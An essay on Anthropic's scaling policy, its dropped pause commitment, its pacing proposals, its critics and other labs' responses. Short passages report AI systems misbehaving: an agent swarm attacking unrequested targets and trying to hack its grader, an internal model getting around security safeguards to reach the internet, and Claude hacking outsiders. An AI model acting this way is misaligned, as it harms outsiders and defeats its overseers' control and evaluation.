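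Risk reports come out every three to six months and cover some internal models as well as public ones. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risks are acceptable. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep Anthropic to its mission, must also approve. Version 3.0 required outside review only when a report covered a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, and had significant redactions. Anthropic chose to start some reviews earlier.

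An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations:

- If it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If every competitor at that level has strong safety measures, it will match or exceed them, and delay until it can.
- If one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

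The last of these commitments makes the race to the top company policy, since Anthropic promises to respond to a rival's good example as it hopes rivals will respond to its own. But the appendix doesn't require a delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation Anthropic says it fears. Karnofsky describes these commitments more as a signal of intentions than as a solution to the coordination problem.

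The latest version of the policy, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. Since version 3.1, the policy has stated that Anthropic may pause even when the appendix doesn't require it. Version 3.2 gave the Trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 narrowed guaranteed access to completely unredacted risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

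The rewrite soon made a practical difference. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on what it expected from future models. Under the current policy, meeting the threshold calls for ambitious security research, closer monitoring of AI development, alignment assessments and reviewed risk reports. A similar threshold in the old policy called for security against state attackers. In February, Karnofsky had seen no plausible way to reach that level of security in time without pausing, potentially for years, or doing something about as drastic. If the old commitment had stood, Anthropic would probably have had to choose between pausing and using its escape clause within nine months.

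### Was a promise broken?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP "binds them to a mast". He says some told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. He had been asking because he thought Anthropic had broken an earlier promise not to push AI capabilities forward, and employees offered the RSP as the commitment he should hold them to.

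In 2023, a critic complained that the RSP didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. According to Mowshowitz, Hubinger also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would eventually force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on whether they would, and by April 2026 the probability was near zero.

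Karnofsky answers that a voluntary pause was never a main goal. He wanted policies that would make companies work harder on safeguards, give regulators practices to copy and build agreement about the risks. METR had suggested an escape clause in its original explanation of scaling policies, for a company whose rivals rushed ahead, and Karnofsky always expected the first version to change a great deal. But he wishes the original RSP had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment. Habryka accepts that Karnofsky was consistent and directs his complaint at other employees.

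The escape clauses are a weaker defence than they first appear. Williams and Freund describe how they expanded. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Both clauses required someone else to pose the danger first, but Mowshowitz points out that version 3.0 allows Anthropic to cross a threshold first, without any such rival.

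Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so revising it didn't breach the text. But it did break a promise in the ordinary sense, because employees had cited the commitment to pause to reassure people who were deciding whether to work for the company or support it, and Anthropic withdrew that commitment before it had ever made the company pause. Habryka and Mowshowitz both think Anthropic was right to abandon an unworkable commitment and should still be held accountable for making it. Mowshowitz also credits the company with announcing the change before breaking the old rules.

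He promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. On November 30, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It is too early to know how long the pause will last or what it will cost. A company can evidently pause without having promised to, but rivals and governments can't plan around a decision it is free to reverse.

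Williams and Freund were initially quite negative about version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They had doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a commitment the company wouldn't keep. They valued the risk reports, especially the coverage of internal models, but noted that Anthropic would still largely be "grading its own homework". They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new disclosures.

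### Regulation after all?

Hubinger has defended his 2023 comments, saying they described where the policy's lines were and didn't guarantee that Anthropic wouldn't move them. But he now thinks people should put less weight on the theory behind scaling policies. After version 3.0 came out, he wrote that the theory depended heavily on governments turning the policies into regulation, which had become extremely unlikely.

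By December 2026, this looked too pessimistic. Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, which the newsletter Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require outside approval before a company released an advanced model. Every version of the RSP had left that decision to Anthropic. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Amodei now asks for his own version of a federal speed limit, to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

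None of the three is law, and the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer, so Hubinger may still be right about what Congress will pass. If a bill does pass, the RSP's supporters could say that voluntary frameworks gave legislators something to build on. It would be harder to credit the thresholds, since Anthropic concluded in February that they had done little to create agreement about the risks. Congress would also be imposing a duty to stop after Anthropic, the first company to volunteer for one, had given it up.

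## Does staying at the frontier undo the good the example does?

A leading lab lowers the risk from AI when other companies copy its safety work, and raises it when they rush to catch up with its models. Staying at the frontier makes sense only if the copying does more good than the rush does harm. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field, so he and his critics disagree mostly about the size of these two effects, which nobody has measured.

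### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using made-up numbers throughout, that the chance of an AI catastrophe would be 20% without Anthropic. If Anthropic leads, other companies copy enough of its safety work to lower that chance by three percentage points. If it stays a little behind the leaders, other companies copy less and the chance falls by only two points. If Anthropic makes dangerous AI arrive sooner, each month lost adds half a point, because everyone has less time to prepare.

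| Anthropic's position | Cut from copying | Months of acceleration | Added by acceleration | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't exist | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| A little behind | 2 points | 1 | 0.5 points | 18.5% |
| Leads | 3 points | 2 | 1 point | 18% |
| Leads | 3 points | 4 | 2 points | 19% |
| Leads | 3 points | 12 | 6 points | 23% |

With two months of acceleration, leading is the best option in the table. With twelve, the world would be safer if Anthropic had never existed. With four, Amodei is right that the total risk is lower with Anthropic than without it, but this doesn't justify leading, because dropping back would be better.

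The harm from speeding up AI development by a month probably also changes over time. In his September essay, Amodei argued that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compared studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, Anthropic would do a lot of harm by speeding up development today, even though it did little by doing so in 2023.

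The field has sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. How much Anthropic contributed to this speedup is a separate question, since OpenAI had plenty of other reasons to improve its models.

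Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic's lead encourages rivals to race to superintelligence as well as to the "top". He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers Anthropic's idea of the top woefully inadequate, especially as Amodei admits that the race to the top also works from second place. Mowshowitz would make the table's cut from copying much smaller.

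### Calvin's list and Amodei's

The dispute became much more specific in October 2026, after someone leaked a draft AI bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Mowshowitz described the bill as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, was unhappy with how Anthropic answered the resulting criticism. He wrote on October 19 that the company was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). He listed nine things Anthropic had done that made him wonder what kind of company it was, and Amodei replied at length two days later.

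Four of Calvin's items are about speed. Anthropic had set up a team to design its own chips, made deals for $500 billion of computing power, spent heavily on using AI to accelerate AI research, and handed a growing share of its development work to Claude. Two are about weaker commitments: version 3.0 of the RSP, and a separate "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules for models used only inside the company.

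The remaining three are about Anthropic's dealings with government. In a letter to Congress that it later walked back, the company said that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". After the White House announced an accord on superintelligence, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". The third is the draft bill, which Calvin thought would make it enormously hard for the executive branch to block a dangerous system.

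Amodei answered with nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. The company had Mythos-class models in February, but until June, when it had stronger safeguards, it limited them to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. He thought this had probably lost it much of a several-month lead. He also cited its strict biological safeguards and its support for SB 53 when AI regulation was very unpopular. The other six were his essay calling for stronger laws, a clash with the Department of War, support for export controls, a refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, detailed risk reports and system cards, and a contribution of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund.

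He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the "second place" comment and the draft bill better, and took responsibility for all three. He called the items about speed ordinary business that predated his call for pacing, and said the weaker commitments gave the company necessary flexibility. He also wrote that much of what Calvin criticised follows from Anthropic's theory of change. On this view, the compute deals are part of the safety strategy, because Anthropic needs them to stay at the frontier.

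According to Constantin, Amodei said in his defence that rivals sometimes use Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point against it. This weakens his case. Some customers must prefer looser filters, or the pitch wouldn't be worth making, and those customers reward companies for not copying Anthropic.

Nobody could work out Anthropic's net effect from the two lists. Amodei's list covers what the company gave up, but a company can give up a great deal without making the world much safer. Mowshowitz also thinks that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see. Calvin's list includes computing power that Anthropic bought, some of which other developers would have used if Anthropic hadn't.

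The Mythos delay is probably Amodei's best example, since it gave defenders four months to prepare, but the benefit may be short-lived. Constantin notes that by October Anthropic was saying a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

### Other critics

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led an internal research infrastructure team, and quit in the summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) argues that the strategy gives Anthropic a reason to keep distrusting other labs. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it doesn't trust anyone else to lead, so the better it thinks of OpenAI, the harder it becomes to defend its own acceleration. Zarkesh worries that this makes cooperation harder just when the labs need to agree on how to slow down.

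The best reply is that Amodei and his co-founders distrusted OpenAI's leadership before they adopted the strategy. That distrust is why they left, and they may have been right. But the strategy could still make people at Anthropic slow to notice if OpenAI improves. Zarkesh found it deeply unsettling to consider that well-intentioned work might have made the world worse, and only fully recognised this motivated reasoning after leaving.

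Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says a company that fears catastrophe must work to change its circumstances, and that being the most careful company in a race it thinks could kill everyone isn't enough. Anthropic can now answer that it is lobbying for legal limits on the whole industry, including itself. That answer was much weaker when Anthropic was asking only for disclosure, and the leaked bill also weakened it.

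Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, objects that companies shouldn't set their own pace at all. Amodei largely agrees, since he wants the government to be able to block both training and releases. Until Congress passes a law, though, each company has to decide how fast to go. Karpf's objection still applies to Anthropic's current delay, because the company chose its length and will decide for itself in January whether it has made enough progress to resume.

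CA23, who writes on LessWrong, doubts that there will be much of a lead to use for safety. Amodei's own figures support this. He writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. His best reply is that if the American companies slow down together, they can use their shared lead over China, which is longer than any one company's lead over the others.

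That may not be long enough either. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an international agreement. Lifland says Amodei seems to think a slowdown within the United States would be enough.

### Should Anthropic just stop?

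Even if Anthropic is speeding up a dangerous race, leaving it unilaterally can make a good outcome less likely. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues against stopping unilaterally in *Against SURA* (October 2026). A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gives an example with illustrative odds. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance when another company does, then by stopping Anthropic would lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points.

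That is the most favourable version of the calculation, because it assumes that Anthropic will finish first if it stays in the race. If it has only a one-in-three chance of finishing first, staying in gives about a 67% chance of a good outcome, and the advantage over stopping shrinks to about seven percentage points. Acceleration could easily cancel that out. The argument also depends on who finishes first, although Amodei says the race to the top does not. If he relies on this argument, he has to distrust rivals, which is what Zarkesh complains about.

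The case for Anthropic stopping alone would be stronger if that persuaded governments to act or made the other companies slow down, and weaker if its researchers and computing power moved to competitors. Lifland's preferred plan avoids much of this problem. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to show China it was serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, it would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

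Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

### Pacing

Amodei's alternative is to stay at the frontier while slowing the whole field down, Anthropic included. In his September essay, he gives recursive self-improvement as one reason for changing his mind and an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face as another. In that incident, a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

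His plan had three steps. Each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators to check whether it kept its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The evaluators matter to the other two steps because companies won't trust a shared limit that nobody can verify.

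In November, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for American legislation. Anthropic already takes some steps towards each one, but usually does less than the proposed law would require.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does now |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally | Publishes risk reports every three to six months |
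| Testing and auditing | Compulsory tests by government or licensed outsiders | Has had outside reviews of some reports |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access at every frontier company | Has begun working with them |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve future ones | Is trying a 14-day wait |
| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment past set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security | Has delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks |

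He also wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that it should not weaken companies' liability for harm. This is very different from the leaked bill, which critics had attacked only weeks earlier for overriding state law. Anthropic's critics may have had more influence on this point than any of its competitors.

The pretraining delay runs from November to January, and Amodei says no security incident prompted it. Anthropic wants the time to protect its models better against theft and to improve their alignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% at the market open after the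 announcement. That fits Amodei's claim that a careful company can succeed commercially, although one morning's trading is weak evidence.

Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone would know if the delay was real. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and be using the time for later training stages, as it would have anyway. Someone replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause. Embedded evaluators could settle the question more reliably, if Anthropic lets them publish the answer.

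Lifland estimates that the six-week delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The gain is probably so small because research continues during the delay. A 14-day wait would do more if companies kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60-to-90-day wait would delay them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. All these estimates are uncertain, and the last two assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

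If Lifland is even roughly right, the time lost to Anthropic's delay has almost no effect by itself. The delay could still do a lot of good through the reassigned staff's work, or by getting other companies to slow down too.

### Who followed?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk, founder of the rival developer xAI, endorsed the idea of pacing. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came soon after Amodei's September essay, and he says it advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Altman describing the accord as an agreement among labs to establish safety standards and best practices. These are statements of support and promises to act later, so they are weak evidence that Anthropic's example works.

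OpenAI slowed down about two months before Anthropic's delay began, so it wasn't copying Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI put off training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access.

In the clearest case of one company matching another, OpenAI moved first, whereas Amodei's theory emphasises other companies following Anthropic. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5. He acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Zarkesh called it "a true olive branch", because OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate.

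On December 4, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and said the company was "responding in kind". OpenAI set this example, not Anthropic, but it shows that an example can spread between frontier labs within two weeks, even when following it means giving away closely guarded information.

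Anthropic may still have had some influence on it. When Pachocki wrote about shared safety measures, he linked to Amodei's September essay, so he evidently had the proposal in mind. That link is better evidence of Anthropic's influence than any available for the spread of scaling policies. Pachocki took only the goal from Amodei, since Anthropic had not published a loss curve for him to imitate.

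OpenAI has also proposed norms. Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross "common limits", based on pretraining loss and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. This looks a lot like the if-then commitment that Anthropic dropped in February, except that it would bind every company at once. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amodei's proposals set no such limit and deal mainly with how fast companies build more capable AI and under what safeguards.

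Loss would be a difficult basis for a shared limit. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar loss scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, because most of the improvement came from later stages of training. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word, which lowers their loss per piece. A common limit that ignored this difference would therefore stop Anthropic sooner than OpenAI.

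Kaplan praises loss as a research tool but says it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and makes a separate proposal. The objections may be sound. Zarkesh had predicted a week earlier that almost any pacing mechanism would face reasonable arguments against it, and that even Anthropic might struggle to separate those arguments from its competitive interests.
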